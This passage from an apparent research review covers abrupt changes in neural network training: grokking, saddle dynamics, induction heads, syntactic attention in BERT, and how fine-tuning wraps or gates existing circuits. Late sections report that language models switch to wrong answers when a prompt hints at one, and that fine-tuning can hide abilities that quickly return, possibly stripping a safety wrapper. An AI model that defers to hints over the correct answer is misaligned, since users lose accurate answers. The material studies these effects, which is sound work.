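A starting value a thousand times smaller doubles the time to the midpoint but leaves the rise exactly as steep. While *a* is small, it multiplies by about 7.4 in every unit of time, so the plateau would be a steady climb on a logarithmic scale, and nothing special happens when the rise begins.

Stronger patterns are learned sooner, because the timescale is proportional to 1/s. If a second pattern has a strength of 0.5 and also starts at 0.000001, it reaches its midpoint at about 13.1, well after the first has been learned. The loss therefore falls in steps. Saxe and colleagues found that the formula roughly matched linear networks that started from small random weights. It also roughly matched a nonlinear network on the same task, but they warn that this probably depends on the problem.

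During the plateau, the network is near a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss falls in at least one direction, as the ground does on either side of a mountain pass. Unlike a metastable state, a saddle has no barrier holding the network in place. In these linear networks, every point with zero gradient is either a saddle or a best possible solution.

*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) extends this explanation to several other architectures. A solution that a narrow network can reach also exists in a wider one, usually as a saddle. Training can then move from a solution that needs one unit (a neuron, an attention head or a similar repeated part) to one that needs two, and so on, with a plateau near each saddle.

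They identify two reasons why networks learn the pieces one at a time. In linear networks, the data determine the order, because stronger patterns grow faster. In a simplified form of attention without a softmax, the initial weights matter more, because each head grows faster as it gets larger. The simplest equation for this kind of growth is dv/dt = v², where v is the size of a head. If one head starts at 0.010 and another at 0.009, the first reaches 1 after 99 units of time, when the second has reached only 0.08.

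These two explanations make different predictions, which Zhang and colleagues confirmed in simulations. Adding heads to the attention model shortened its plateaus because the largest starting values were closer together. Widening a linear network had little effect. Making all the patterns equally strong removed the later plateaus in the linear network but only shortened them in the attention model. With larger random initial weights, the plateaus gradually faded in both models.

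### What this explains about grokking

Noise does not carry a grokking network over a barrier, at least when the task is to learn the multiplication tables of groups. If it did, as has been proposed, more noise should substantially shorten the delay before grokking. Jeong and colleagues increased the power of the gradient noise a hundredfold, and the delay changed by a factor of only 1.10. Networks also grokked with exact gradients.

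Jeong and colleagues' results fit compounding growth better. Before looking at the data, they wrote down five possible formulas linking the delay to the share of the embedding that starts in the subspace the task requires. The best was a power law with a fixed minimum time. Fitted only to networks with an artificial head start, it predicted the median grokking step of ordinary networks to within 1.4%. The other four missed by at least 29%, including a logarithmic formula, the form Saxe's equation suggests. So the two-weight model gives the right shape of curve but doesn't match this case in detail. The equation dv/dt = v² would also give a power law, but with an exponent of 1, while the fitted exponents were 3.2 and 4.4 in two sets of seeds. Jeong and colleagues say the mechanism behind their formula is not established.

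The mathematics is also incomplete. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) notes that formal results cover linear networks and some two-layer nonlinear ones with particular training data, and that no one has established saddle-to-saddle dynamics over a whole training run in deeper networks. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) analyses how deep networks leave the first saddle, at zero weights.

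Saddles explain the sudden drop in loss but not the gap between training and test performance. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) combines both effects in a model simple enough to solve. Each input has one weak feature that always indicates the right answer and hundreds of random features unrelated to it. The network's coefficient for the useful feature is a product of two weights, as in Saxe's equation, while each random feature has a single weight. The network quickly fits the training examples using chance correlations between the random features and the answers. The useful feature's coefficient grows along a logistic curve, and it takes longer to grow when the feature's signal is weaker.

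With 400 examples and 360 random features, the model reached high training accuracy early and 95% test accuracy much later, at about the time the theory predicted. It did so without weight decay, and adding weight decay could prevent generalisation. In the final solution, the coefficient of the useful feature falls linearly as weight decay increases, until it reaches zero at a threshold, and it stays at zero beyond that. This is a continuous transition across settings, with weight decay as the control parameter. The same model changes smoothly over time within a single run.

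### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory deals with models in which many different weight settings compute the same function, as they do in neural networks. It gives Bayesian phase transitions their exact definition. Given n training examples, a region of weight settings gets a share of the probability proportional to e^(−F), where F is the region's free energy. To a good approximation for large n,

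F ≈ nL + λ log n,

where L is the average loss of the best solution in the region and λ measures that solution's complexity. (The logarithm is natural, and the formula leaves out smaller terms.) Each new example adds to the first term at a constant rate, while the second grows more and more slowly. A simple solution with a higher loss can therefore have the lower free energy when data are scarce, and lose that advantage as n grows.

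Suppose a simple solution has L = 0.10 and λ = 10, and a complex one has L = 0.05 and λ = 50:

| Examples (n) | F, simple solution | F, complex solution | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 169.1 | 395.4 | simple, overwhelmingly |
| 7,000 | 788.5 | 792.7 | simple, by about 60 to 1 |
| 7,200 | 808.8 | 804.1 | complex, by about 110 to 1 |
| 10,000 | 1,092.1 | 960.5 | complex, overwhelmingly |

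The free energies of the two solutions are equal near n = 7,100. Each free energy changes smoothly, but adding less than 3% more data reverses the odds between the solutions. This is a Bayesian phase transition, and it can happen without either solution changing.

The complexity λ is the local learning coefficient, which *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) defines through volume. Each solution is surrounded by a set of weight settings whose loss is within a small tolerance ε of its own. As ε shrinks, the volume of that set shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, sometimes with an extra logarithmic factor. For the loss w₁² + w₂², the set is a disc with area πε, so λ = 1. For w₁²w₂⁴, the loss stays low along both axes and λ = 1/4. Dividing the tolerance by 100 divides the first area by 100 and the second by only about 3.2. A lower coefficient means more of the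 surrounding weight settings work nearly as well, so the solution needs less precise weights.

If the loss rose quadratically in every direction around a solution, λ would be half the number of weights. In neural networks it is usually lower, and researchers have to estimate it. Lau and colleagues move the weights randomly near a solution, while pulling them back towards it, and measure how much the loss rises on average. Their estimates matched known values for linear networks with up to 100 million weights. When they trained an image classifier with higher learning rates or smaller batches, the estimated λ was lower, even among networks whose training loss had fallen to nearly zero.

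### Why more data is not the same as more training

Chen and colleagues tested the free-energy formula on their toy network that compresses six features into two numbers. One solution arranges five features as a pentagon and leaves out the sixth, and another arranges all six as a hexagon. The hexagon has a lower loss than the pentagon (0.048 versus 0.069) but a higher learning coefficient (8.5 versus 7). The formula predicted that the hexagon would become more probable than the pentagon at about 600 examples. When the researchers sampled weights from the Bayesian distribution, the switch came between 600 and 700 examples.

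Chen and colleagues never saw gradient descent move a network from a pentagon to a hexagon, even in a set of experiments with 1,000 training examples, comfortably above the critical number. In those experiments, the networks passed through various four-sided arrangements and some reached a pentagon. The researchers write that there is "no *necessary* relation" between the two kinds of transition.

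Training with gradient descent can differ from what the Bayesian calculation predicts. The calculation compares regions by their total probability, however far apart they are, but gradient descent has to follow a path from its current weights, and a barrier may block that path. The calculation also varies the number of examples, n, whereas most grokking experiments keep the dataset fixed and vary the number of steps. Training for twice as long on the same 1,000 examples doesn't double n. If a model sees each example only once, n does rise with the number of steps, but the weights at a given step still depend on the path taken.

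The theory still provides a useful measurement, the estimated learning coefficient. In the toy network, the coefficient rose with nearly every drop in loss, as Chen and colleagues' conjecture about Bayesian transitions would suggest. Grokking, as the efficiency account describes it, goes in the opposite direction, from a less efficient memorised solution to a more efficient general one. A change in the coefficient can show that the geometry around the solution has changed, including in language models, but it doesn't identify the mechanism or show that the change was discrete.

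### What sets the length of the delay

Other explanations focus on the size of the weights. According to Varma and colleagues' summary, Liu and colleagues (2023) made networks grok on tasks outside arithmetic by starting them with very large weights. The networks memorised quickly, but regularisation then took a long time to shrink the weights to a size at which the networks generalised.

*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) turns this into a formula. For plain SGD, the delay is proportional to

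log(N₁/N₂) / (learning rate × weight decay),

where N₁ and N₂ are the sums of squared weights in the memorising and general solutions. In 293 runs on modular arithmetic and sparse parity, the delay was close to inversely proportional to weight decay and to the learning rate, and it also grew with the logarithm of the ratio. Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, reaches the same dependence on learning rate and weight decay for linear models. Once such a model fits its training data, it can still change its weights in directions that leave every training answer the same. In those directions, weight decay is the only force acting on the weights, so it sets the pace.

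Grokking may also involve a shift from lazy to rich learning. In lazy learning, a network's internal features hardly change, and training finds a new way to combine them. In rich learning, the features change too. A network might memorise lazily and generalise only after it has built better features. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) proposes that weight decay drives the second stage by stopping the network from fitting the training answers exactly. The small remaining error keeps changing the features after training accuracy has reached its maximum. Networks trained on modular addition, using an 84 × 90 grid of learning rates and weight decays, showed the predicted scaling. They also matched the predicted boundaries beyond which weight decay was too strong for the network to generalise or even to fit the data.

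All of these accounts use weight decay to explain the timing of the jump. It can't be the only factor, because the slow stage in Gning and Dohmatob's model comes from a weak signal. They suggest that lazy-to-rich transitions may similarly reflect one fast and one slow process, without a distinct change of state.

The limits of computer arithmetic can lengthen the delay or stop generalisation altogether. A standard 32-bit number has about seven significant digits, so adding less than about 0.00000006 to 1 leaves exactly 1. Once the correct logit leads all the others by about 17, the softmax rounds the correct answer's probability to 1, and the computed loss for that example is exactly zero. A network without weight decay can reach this point by enlarging its weights, and then has almost no gradient left to learn from. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) describes a related remedy,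 which removes the part of each gradient that points along the existing weights and so only rescales them. Networks trained this way generalise much sooner.

### Which conditions are missing in fine-tuning

Many of these explanations depend on long training with strong weight decay. Varma and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, so weight decay alone would shrink the weights by a factor of e (about 2.7) in 1,000 steps. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and a weight decay of 0.01, ordinary values for fine-tuning, the same shrinkage would take ten million steps. A run of 3,000 steps would shrink the weights by 0.03%. If the speed of grokking depends on how fast weight decay shrinks the weights, most fine-tuning runs end long before grokking could finish.

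Fine-tuning also tends to use small batches and only a few passes through the data, whereas many grokking experiments use the whole training set at every step for thousands of epochs. Jeong and colleagues found that switching to small batches can remove the plateau, so that networks memorise and generalise almost together. Measured in epochs, their networks generalised about forty times faster and took about three times longer to memorise. If a model sees each example only once, it can't repeatedly fit the same examples, so any sudden drop in its loss needs another explanation, such as a saddle.

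The theory of training from small random weights also doesn't apply to a pretrained model, whose weights are already large and structured. But large initial weights don't rule out plateaus. When Zhang and colleagues started linear networks from large weights confined to a few patterns, the loss dropped immediately and then went through plateaus as the network learned the remaining patterns. A pretrained model that lacks one component of a new skill might behave similarly, but their result is for linear networks.

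LoRA changes the starting point differently, because only one of its two matrices starts at zero. In Saxe's equations, a pair of weights that starts at 0 and 1 has no plateau, because the weight at 0 immediately grows at full speed. A plateau appears only if the other matrix's random values are small in the direction relevant to the task. With LoRA, weight decay acts only on the two small matrices, so it pulls the model back towards its pretrained state and doesn't penalise circuits that already exist in the frozen weights. Under the efficiency argument, training would then favour reusing an old circuit over building a new one, even if the new one would need smaller weights in a network trained from scratch.

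## Do language models show sudden internal changes during pretraining?

Language models are trained on most of their pretraining text only once, so they can rarely grok in the original sense. Some of their abilities still appear within a short part of pretraining. To find out what changes inside the models at those points, researchers have followed known circuits across checkpoints, removed components and intervened during training, as in the toy-model studies.

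### Induction heads

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues describe the best-known case in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). They trained 34 transformers, the largest with 13 billion weights, and measured how much better each one predicts later tokens in a text than earlier ones. Their in-context learning score is the loss at the 50th token minus the loss at the 500th. A score of 0.4 means that the probability of the correct token is typically about 1.5 times as high at the 500th token as at the 50th.

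In every model with more than one layer, the score rose from below 0.15 to about 0.4 early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and then stayed there. The final score was about the same for small and large models. The only visible bump in the average loss curve occurred in the same window.

Induction heads formed in that window too. Given A B C A B, the circuit predicts C in three steps:

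1. In an early layer, a "previous-token head" copies information about each token to the position after it. The position of C now also carries the information that B came before it.
2. In a later layer, the induction head computes a query at the final B that matches any position preceded by B. The key at C matches, so the head attends to C.
3. The head copies what it finds there to the output, which raises the logit for C.

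A one-layer transformer can't do this, because it computes the key at C from C alone. The one-layer models never formed induction heads, and their scores stayed low.

The models' predictions changed in the way this circuit would change them. They improved on text that repeated an earlier sequence and got worse where the repetition broke off. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, for example, "Mrs" is followed by "Dursley" twice before "Mrs Potter" appears, and predictions for that "Potter" got worse during the window.

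To test whether the circuit was the cause, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that induction heads would be easier to form. In this "smeared key" design, each head uses a mixture of the current token's key and the previous token's key:

new key at position j = s × (key at j) + (1 − s) × (key at j − 1)

The model learns s, a number between 0 and 1, separately for each head. The key at C can now include B's key, so a single head can match the final B without using an earlier layer. With this change, one-layer models acquired in-context learning and two-layer models acquired it earlier, so changing when the circuit formed also changed when in-context learning appeared.

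They also removed heads from trained models and found that, in small models without MLPs, almost all the in-context learning came from induction heads. They ran no such tests on their largest models, where the evidence is mainly that the two changes happen together. They thought other circuits that also depend on heads in different layers working together might form in the same window and contribute to in-context learning.

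Both the mechanism and the behaviour changed sharply here, relative to the length of a whole pretraining run. The window covers 1–2% of training for the large models, but at about a million tokens per step, that is still about 2,400 steps. The shape of the change is easier to see in the small models, because Olsson and colleagues saved them every 50 steps. They saved the larger models only each time the number of steps doubled, so at most one snapshot of each falls inside the window.

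### Why the loss drops so steeply

Later, in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) studied the parts of the circuit as it formed. They trained a two-layer transformer without MLPs on sequences of two labelled images followed by a third image to label. The third image always showed the same handwritten character as one of the first two. The labels changed at random from sequence to sequence, so the network had to find the matching image and copy its label. It first learned to guess between the two labels it had just seen, and its accuracy stayed at 50% for a while. Then the loss dropped suddenly and accuracy rose to 99.99%.

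All the heads in the second layer came to behave somewhat like induction heads, and their contributions added up. The strongest head alone gave about 98% accuracy, as did all the others together. But when Singh and colleagues switched off all but one second-layer head throughout training, the loss still dropped abruptly, though somewhat later, whichever head they kept. So the adding up of many gradual changes, which Barez and colleagues describe, can't explain why the drop is steep in this network.

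They looked for the cause inside the circuit by "clamping": they fixed one part of the computation in its finished form from the first step and let the network learn the rest. Three parts turned out to matter:

- attending to the previous token and copying it forward
- matching the query to the right key
- copying the label to the output

The drop in loss took about 200,000 steps with nothing clamped and about 75,000 with the first part supplied. The loss fell along a smooth exponential curve with no plateau when the network had only the copying left to learn, and along a nearly exponential curve when it had only the matching left.

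The explanation is a version of the two-weight equation of Saxe and colleagues. Suppose the circuit works only as well as the product of three strengths, a, b and c, and the product should reach 1. Gradient descent then changes *a* at the rate

da/dt = bc(1 − abc).

As in the two-weight case, the strengths hardly change while they are all small. If *b* and *c* are already 1, the equation becomes d*a*/d*t* = 1 − *a*, and *a* starts rising at once.

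This also explained changes in when the drop happened. Adding more kinds of image made the matching slower to learn, adding more labels made the copying slower to learn, and both delayed the drop. Singh and colleagues intervened during training, which gives stronger evidence about the cause than studying saved checkpoints can. However, they used a small network and artificial data, and nobody has repeated the clamping experiment on a large language model.

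Two more recent studies of small transformers support the view that the change is steep but continuous. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes training with 19 numbers that summarise the weights. Only three grew large, and together they form an induction head. When only those three could change, networks learned in much the same way, and slightly faster. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) reduces the problem to two numbers, the strength of attention to the previous token and the strength of the match. The loss is nearly flat when both are close to zero, drops at a "sharp cliff" when both are around 1, and is flat again beyond it. Both strengths can vary continuously, so a network can pass through the drop without jumping from one state to another.

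### Attention to grammar

*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023; not the group that studied pentagons and hexagons) followed a different mechanism during the training of BERT, a language model that predicts hidden words from the text on both sides of them. The internal change clearly came before the behaviour. In trained models of this kind, some attention heads specialise in grammatical relations. One head might link a noun to its adjective, and another a verb to its object.

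To measure this "syntactic attention structure", they used the heads' attention to guess which word each word in a sentence depends on, then compared the guesses with a standard annotation. They tested grammatical ability with BLiMP, a collection of English sentence pairs in which one sentence is correct and the other contains a small error. The model passes if it gives the correct sentence the higher score.

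In all three seeds, the syntactic attention score rose suddenly at about the same point in training, just as the loss began to fall steeply. The score then levelled off while the loss kept falling. BLiMP accuracy began to rise rapidly only after that.

Chen and colleagues dated each change to the point where the curve bends most sharply. Every curve has such a point, so finding one doesn't show that the change was abrupt. However, the rapid changes remained when they replaced accuracy with continuous measures, and when they plotted progress against the size of the weights instead of the number of training steps.

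To test for a cause, they added a term to the loss that penalised or rewarded attention between grammatically related words. After 100,000 steps, the averages over three seeds were:

| Training | Loss | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.77 | 74% |
| Syntactic attention penalised throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Syntactic attention rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Syntactic attention penalised for the first 3,000 steps only | 1.75 | 75% |

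When the penalty was applied throughout training, neither the spike in syntactic attention nor the later jump in grammatical accuracy clearly appeared. This is good evidence that the jump in accuracy depends on attention between related words. The penalty is imprecise, however, because it blocks every use of that attention, including any unrelated to grammar. The models trained with it also scored well above the 50% expected from guessing, so they had found some other way to handle part of the task.

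Rewarding syntactic attention throughout training didn't help either. It left grammar unchanged and made the loss much worse. Across ordinary runs with different seeds, the strength of syntactic attention didn't predict how well the model performed. Chen and colleagues think that syntactic attention competes with another useful strategy, which the suppressed models began to learn at around step 6,000. Briefly suppressing syntactic attention made its spike earlier and larger, but the advantage in model quality faded with longer training. After longer suppression, the spike never occurred. The worst models were those for which they stopped the suppression while the other strategy was forming. The final result therefore depended on when the intervention stopped as well as on the settings that followed, at least within the training they observed.

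### Stages without a known circuit

Both of these studies began with a mechanism that researchers already knew how to recognise. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried to find changes without starting from a known mechanism. They estimated the local learning coefficient, the measure of a solution's complexity, throughout training and drew a boundary between two stages wherever the curve of estimates briefly levelled off. They looked for what had changed in each stage only after drawing these boundaries.

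For a two-layer language model with about 3 million weights, the method gave five stages:

| Steps | What changed |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | The model learned which token most often follows each token |
| 900–6,500 | It learned common phrases of three or four tokens and began to use word position |
| 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads formed |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads formed and in-context learning improved |
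| After 17,000 | No significant change found |

Training with other seeds gave similar divisions. The formation of the induction circuit appears longer here than in the 2022 study. Its future heads began to work together in the second stage, before any measurable change in their attention patterns or the model's outputs. The circuit took another 10,500 steps to complete. The boundaries mark pauses between changes, so they don't show that any change was sudden. Hoogland and colleagues expect changes in larger models to be even more gradual.

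They ran the same analysis on a smaller transformer that learned to continue a series of numerical examples. From step 40,000 to step 320,000, its predictions on ordinary inputs improved slowly and steadily, while its predictions on unusually large inputs got worse. Over the same period, the learning coefficient fell and many weights near the output shrank to zero.

The coefficient also fell while the language model's previous-token heads were forming. Neither saddle-to-saddle theory nor the usual account of Bayesian transitions predicts this, since in both a model moves towards more complex solutions. The estimates are also open to some doubt because the coefficient is strictly defined only at a minimum of the loss, and most checkpoints aren't at one, although the estimates were stable in practice. Hoogland and colleagues didn't change anything inside the model to test for a cause, and they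 leave that to future work.

### Learning facts

A model's performance can also plateau because a circuit is missing. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained an eight-layer transformer on invented biographies. Each biography gave a person's name and six attributes, such as birthplace and employer, in varied sentences. They tested the model on new sentences about the same people, so it couldn't succeed by repeating memorised text.

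The model learned in three phases. It first quickly learned how common each attribute value was overall. Its loss then plateaued at the level an ideal predictor would reach without information about individuals. After the plateau, the model gradually learned which attributes belonged to whom. The plateau's length was almost proportional to the number of people in the data.

To predict a birthplace, the model has to retrieve information from the position of the person's name. Its attention to the name was low at first and rose steadily through the plateau. While this attention is low, errors in the predicted birthplace produce only weak, scattered updates at the name, where the model needs to store the fact.

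Zucchet and colleagues tested this by saving a reference model at different points in its training, then training new models from scratch with the saved model's attention patterns in place of their own. The new models learned faster when the patterns came from later in the reference model's plateau, and they had no plateau when the patterns came from after it. Patterns from the first 1,000 steps were worse than those of an untrained model, because attention had by then shifted from the name to the words for the type of attribute.

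So the circuit formed gradually and made the later learning possible, much as in modular addition, but the model didn't learn the facts all at once when the circuit was finished. The plateau was shorter when some people appeared in the data much more often than others, presumably because a circuit built on a few common names also works for the rest.

A related pattern appears when a pretrained model continues training on new facts. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) summarises work in which components at first quickly join and leave the circuits that retrieve a new fact. After a "phase shift point", the set of components settles and training mostly refines what they compute. As summarised, the work shows that reorganisation slows, but not that the circuits jump between two states with nothing in between.

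### Delayed grammar in ordinary pretraining

The studies so far look for sudden changes, but grokking is defined by a delay. To look for a similar delay in pretraining, researchers need a training set and a test set for each ability, and ordinary text isn't divided that way. In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) built the two sets from phrases in the model's training text.

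They used BLiMP again. From each sentence in a pair, they took the shortest phrase that contains the grammatical difference and the words needed to judge it, such as "this sketch" and "this sketches". They then searched the text their models would read in 2,000 steps of pretraining. If either phrase occurred there word for word, the pair went into the "exposed" set, which stands in for the training data. Otherwise it went into the "unexposed" set, which stands in for the test data. The delay is the number of steps between the two sets reaching 80% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%.

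For models with 60 million weights, trained with three seeds, the exposed set came first in five kinds of grammar:

| Grammar | Example (correct / incorrect) | Delay in steps | Seeds with a significant delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun | this sketch / this sketches | 100–500 | 2 of 3 |
| Subject and verb (verb differs) | Paula references / Paula reference | 300–500 | 3 of 3 |
| Subject and verb (noun differs) | students perform / student perform | 300–900 | 2 of 2 |
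| Irregular past forms | the mushroom went / the mushroom gone | 500–600 | 3 of 3 |
| Sentences with "there" | there is soon to be / there is willing to be | 400–500 | 3 of 3 |

In the third row, one seed is missing because its unexposed set never reached 80%. Models with 35 million and 130 million weights generally showed the same order.

Such a delay may reflect familiarity with the words as well as a step from remembered phrases to a general rule. Muckatira and colleagues compared each delay with those from 1,000 random divisions of the same pairs, which rules out the size of the two sets as the explanation. But the random divisions didn't match the sets for how common their words were. Common words are more likely to occur together in the training text, and models may learn their grammar sooner. A pair also counted as exposed if its phrase appeared anywhere in the 2,000 steps, even after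 accuracy had risen.

The researchers also excluded most of BLiMP's 67 tests. They set aside those that the models learned too early, too late or not at all, and those that didn't suit the phrase method, which left six. They then dropped one of the six because it showed no delay. So delays are common among tests where one could be measured, but how common they are in pretraining generally remains an open question.

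Neither the behaviour nor the internal changes were clearly sharp. Accuracy, measured at checkpoints 100 steps apart, rose over hundreds of steps. For most of the five kinds of grammar, the gap in log-probability between correct and incorrect sentences grew over the same period. The overall training loss fell smoothly. Inside the models, correct and incorrect sentences generally became easier to tell apart, though not equally for all five kinds. A few heads began to attend more strongly to the word that determines which form is correct, such as "this" before "sketch". Muckatira and colleagues didn't remove those heads or alter their training, so they showed that these changes accompanied the delay, but not that they caused it.

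### Following many features at once

Each of these studies tracks one ability or one number, whereas a crosscoder can track many "features" at once. It describes a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature is a direction in that activity and often corresponds to a recognisable pattern in the text. Because the checkpoints share a dictionary, researchers can follow the same feature through training and see when it becomes strong.

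Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, found that most features begin to form around a particular point in training, and that more complex ones form later. They connect this with a two-stage process in which a model first learns the statistics of its text and then builds features. They also used attribution, which estimates how much each feature contributes to an output, to link the features to performance on tests. Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025), in *The Birth of Knowledge*, similarly report that features for particular subjects appear at clear thresholds in training time and model size. When many features start forming at the same point, the population of features changes sharply, but each feature may still form slowly.

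*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) shows the opposite case, in which a model changes internally while its behaviour stays steady. It compares checkpoints of Pythia, a family of open language models, taken between 1 billion and 286 billion tokens of training. Early features that responded to particular tokens gave way to features for whole grammatical categories, and this continued after accuracy on grammar tests had levelled off.

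A model may already have the information it needs before its behaviour suddenly changes. Its output depends on its hidden state (the residual stream after the last layer) and its readout, the matrix that turns that state into logits, and training changes both. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Pythia's readout reorganises in a narrow window, 0.4–1.1% of the way through pretraining. At step 1,000, given "The keys to the cabinet", a Pythia model with a billion weights scored "is" above "are". Applying the finished model's readout to the same hidden state put "are" ahead. Simple classifiers could also detect whether the subject was plural before the model's output reflected it.

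Such a classifier shows that the information is present but, as Kendiukhov points out, not that the model uses it. He and colleagues therefore trained small models that differed only in the readout's learning rate. With a higher rate, the readout developed earlier and the outputs caught up with the hidden states sooner, while the final loss hardly changed. They trained each model only once, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

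This affects the earlier dates based on the in-context learning score and BLiMP accuracy more than those based on where heads attend, because only the first two measures depend on the readout. Olsson and colleagues and Chen and colleagues also measured attention directly.

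## Does fine-tuning build new mechanisms or redirect old ones?

Fine-tuning starts from a model that already contains many working circuits. Training can produce the same sudden change in the model's answers by building a new circuit, by switching on one that pretraining built, or by changing only the readout.

A new circuit needs several parts that work together, so a jump caused by building one could come after a long plateau, as it does with induction heads, or even with the delayed generalisation of grokking. Fine-tuning can also cause a jump by switching on an old circuit, which can take very little training and leave the circuit itself almost unchanged. Developers could then, in principle, have found the circuit before fine-tuning began.

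### An old circuit behind a gate

Suppose a pretrained model has a circuit that supports answer B, but another part of the network suppresses it. We can represent the suppression as a gate g, a number that multiplies the circuit's output, so that B's logit is 5g. A rival answer, A, has a fixed logit of 3. Fine-tuning raises g in a straight line from 0 to 1 over 1,000 steps. If A and B are the only possible answers, the results are:

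| Step | g | Logit of B | Probability of B | Top answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.7% | A |
| 400 | 0.400 | 2.000 | 26.9% | A |
| 599 | 0.599 | 2.995 | 49.9% | A |
| 601 | 0.601 | 3.005 | 50.1% | B |
| 800 | 0.800 | 4.000 | 73.1% | B |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 5.000 | 88.1% | B |

The top answer flips just after step 600, when B's logit passes 3, but nothing new forms at that point. The circuit computes the same thing throughout, and g rises by 0.001 at every step.

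On a test with many questions, the flips would happen at about the same time only if the rival answers had similar logits. If those logits ranged from 1 to 4, the flips would be spread between steps 200 and 800, and accuracy would rise gradually.

A researcher could identify this case by setting the gate g to 1 in the original model. If the model then produces answer B, the circuit existed before fine-tuning. Real models have no single labelled gate, but several experiments apply the same idea by removing what fine-tuning added or by activating parts of the original model.

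### Wrappers

*Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (Jain, Kirk et al., 2024) tested whether fine-tuning removes old abilities or only hides them. The experiments used small transformers whose abilities the researchers could control. Some were built with Tracr, which translates a written program directly into a transformer's weights, and others were trained on strings from an artificial grammar, with tasks such as counting how often a letter occurs.

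In the main experiment, a model learned to count letters during pretraining and was then fine-tuned to count only the letter b. In one version, 99.9% of the pretraining examples for this task involved counting a's and 0.1% involved counting b's. In some of the fine-tuning data, every string had exactly one more b than a, so the model could use a shortcut of counting the a's and adding one. Models trained this way did well only on strings where the shortcut worked.

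These models also got much worse at counting a's, but much of the old ability remained. When Jain and colleagues deleted just 5–15 well-chosen neurons, the models could count a's again and got worse at the new task. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity, could still recover the number of a's. Jain and colleagues call the small addition a "wrapper" around the old ability.

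The wrapper was clearest when the fine-tuning learning rate was a hundredth of the pretraining rate. At a tenth, the probe became less accurate in the models that had rarely counted b's before fine-tuning. So fine-tuning at a higher learning rate can damage an old ability as well as hide it.

Jain and colleagues then trained the fine-tuned models to count a's again. When counting b's had been reasonably common in pretraining, the old ability returned within 100–1,000 steps. When it had been rare, the case in which the wrapper was clearest, recovery took about 3,000 steps. A comparison model that had specialised in counting b's from the start took 4,500 steps to learn to count a's, so in the rare case the hidden ability shortened training by only about a third.

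A similar pattern appeared in models that write short children's stories. The models first learned to include plot twists on request, and fine-tuning then discouraged twists. One of these models produced a twist in 12% of its stories, and 300 steps of retraining raised this to 81%. A model with no twists in its pretraining data also started at 12%, but reached only 44% after 300 steps and needed 3,000 to reach 81%. These percentages are rough, since another model went from 88% to 50% and back to 75% during retraining.

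An ability that returns this quickly could look like a sudden new capability to someone who had tested only the fine-tuned model. Jain and colleagues warn that fine-tuning on an apparently unrelated task could accidentally remove a safety wrapper. However, they ran their pruning and probing tests on models after fine-tuning, so the results don't show how suddenly a wrapper forms.

### A similar gate in larger models

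Language models often switch from a correct answer to a wrong one if the prompt contains a hint such as "I think the answer is B". Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, traced the attention heads behind this behavior through post-training, the stages of fine-tuning that turn a pretrained model into an assistant. They tested four kinds of hint on multiple-choice questions. In three models with 7–9 billion weights, resetting the outputs of eight such heads to their values without the hint reversed 69–92% of the switches to the wrong answer. Resetting eight random heads reversed at most 8%.

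Most of the pretrained models already followed hints in plain text. In chat format they rarely answered correctly, so there were few correct answers for a hint to change. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none of which contained hints. It then followed hints in chat format at least as often as a model fine-tuned on 939,000 examples. Resetting eight attention heads identified in another fine-tuned version of Llama reversed 54–73% of the 200-example model's switches from correct to hinted answers.

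A prompt can also produce much of the effect without changing any weights. On questions where a fine-tuned model followed the hint, placing eight turns of ordinary dialogue before the question raised the rate at which the pretrained model followed it from 22% to 69%. Resetting six of the heads reversed about half of the answer changes this caused. Since a prompt alone can activate the circuit in the pretrained model, fine-tuning can't have built it.

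Later training changed how strongly the circuit responded. Gupta and colleagues compared models before and after a final stage of reinforcement learning and found that the effect of hints grew in 12 of 13 comparisons. In two model families, Tulu-3 and OLMo-2, they swapped the attention patterns of six middle layers between the two versions. For hints that suggest an answer, this moved each version 61–73% of the way to the other's level.

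In Tulu, some random sets of six layers initially did as well, apparently because they included the layer with the circuit's main output head. New random sets that avoided the circuit's layers moved less than 30% of the difference. The circuit also mattered much less when the models wrote free-form answers. These comparisons are between finished stages of training, so we can't tell from them whether the gate opened gradually or suddenly within a stage.

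### Circuits before and after fine-tuning

Researchers can also extract the circuit for a task before and after fine-tuning and measure how much the two overlap. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) did this for entity tracking in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*. The prompt lists which object is in each of seven boxes, and the model completes a sentence such as "Box F contains the". In Llama-7B, they found a circuit of 72 attention heads that locates the position of the right object and then copies the object from there.

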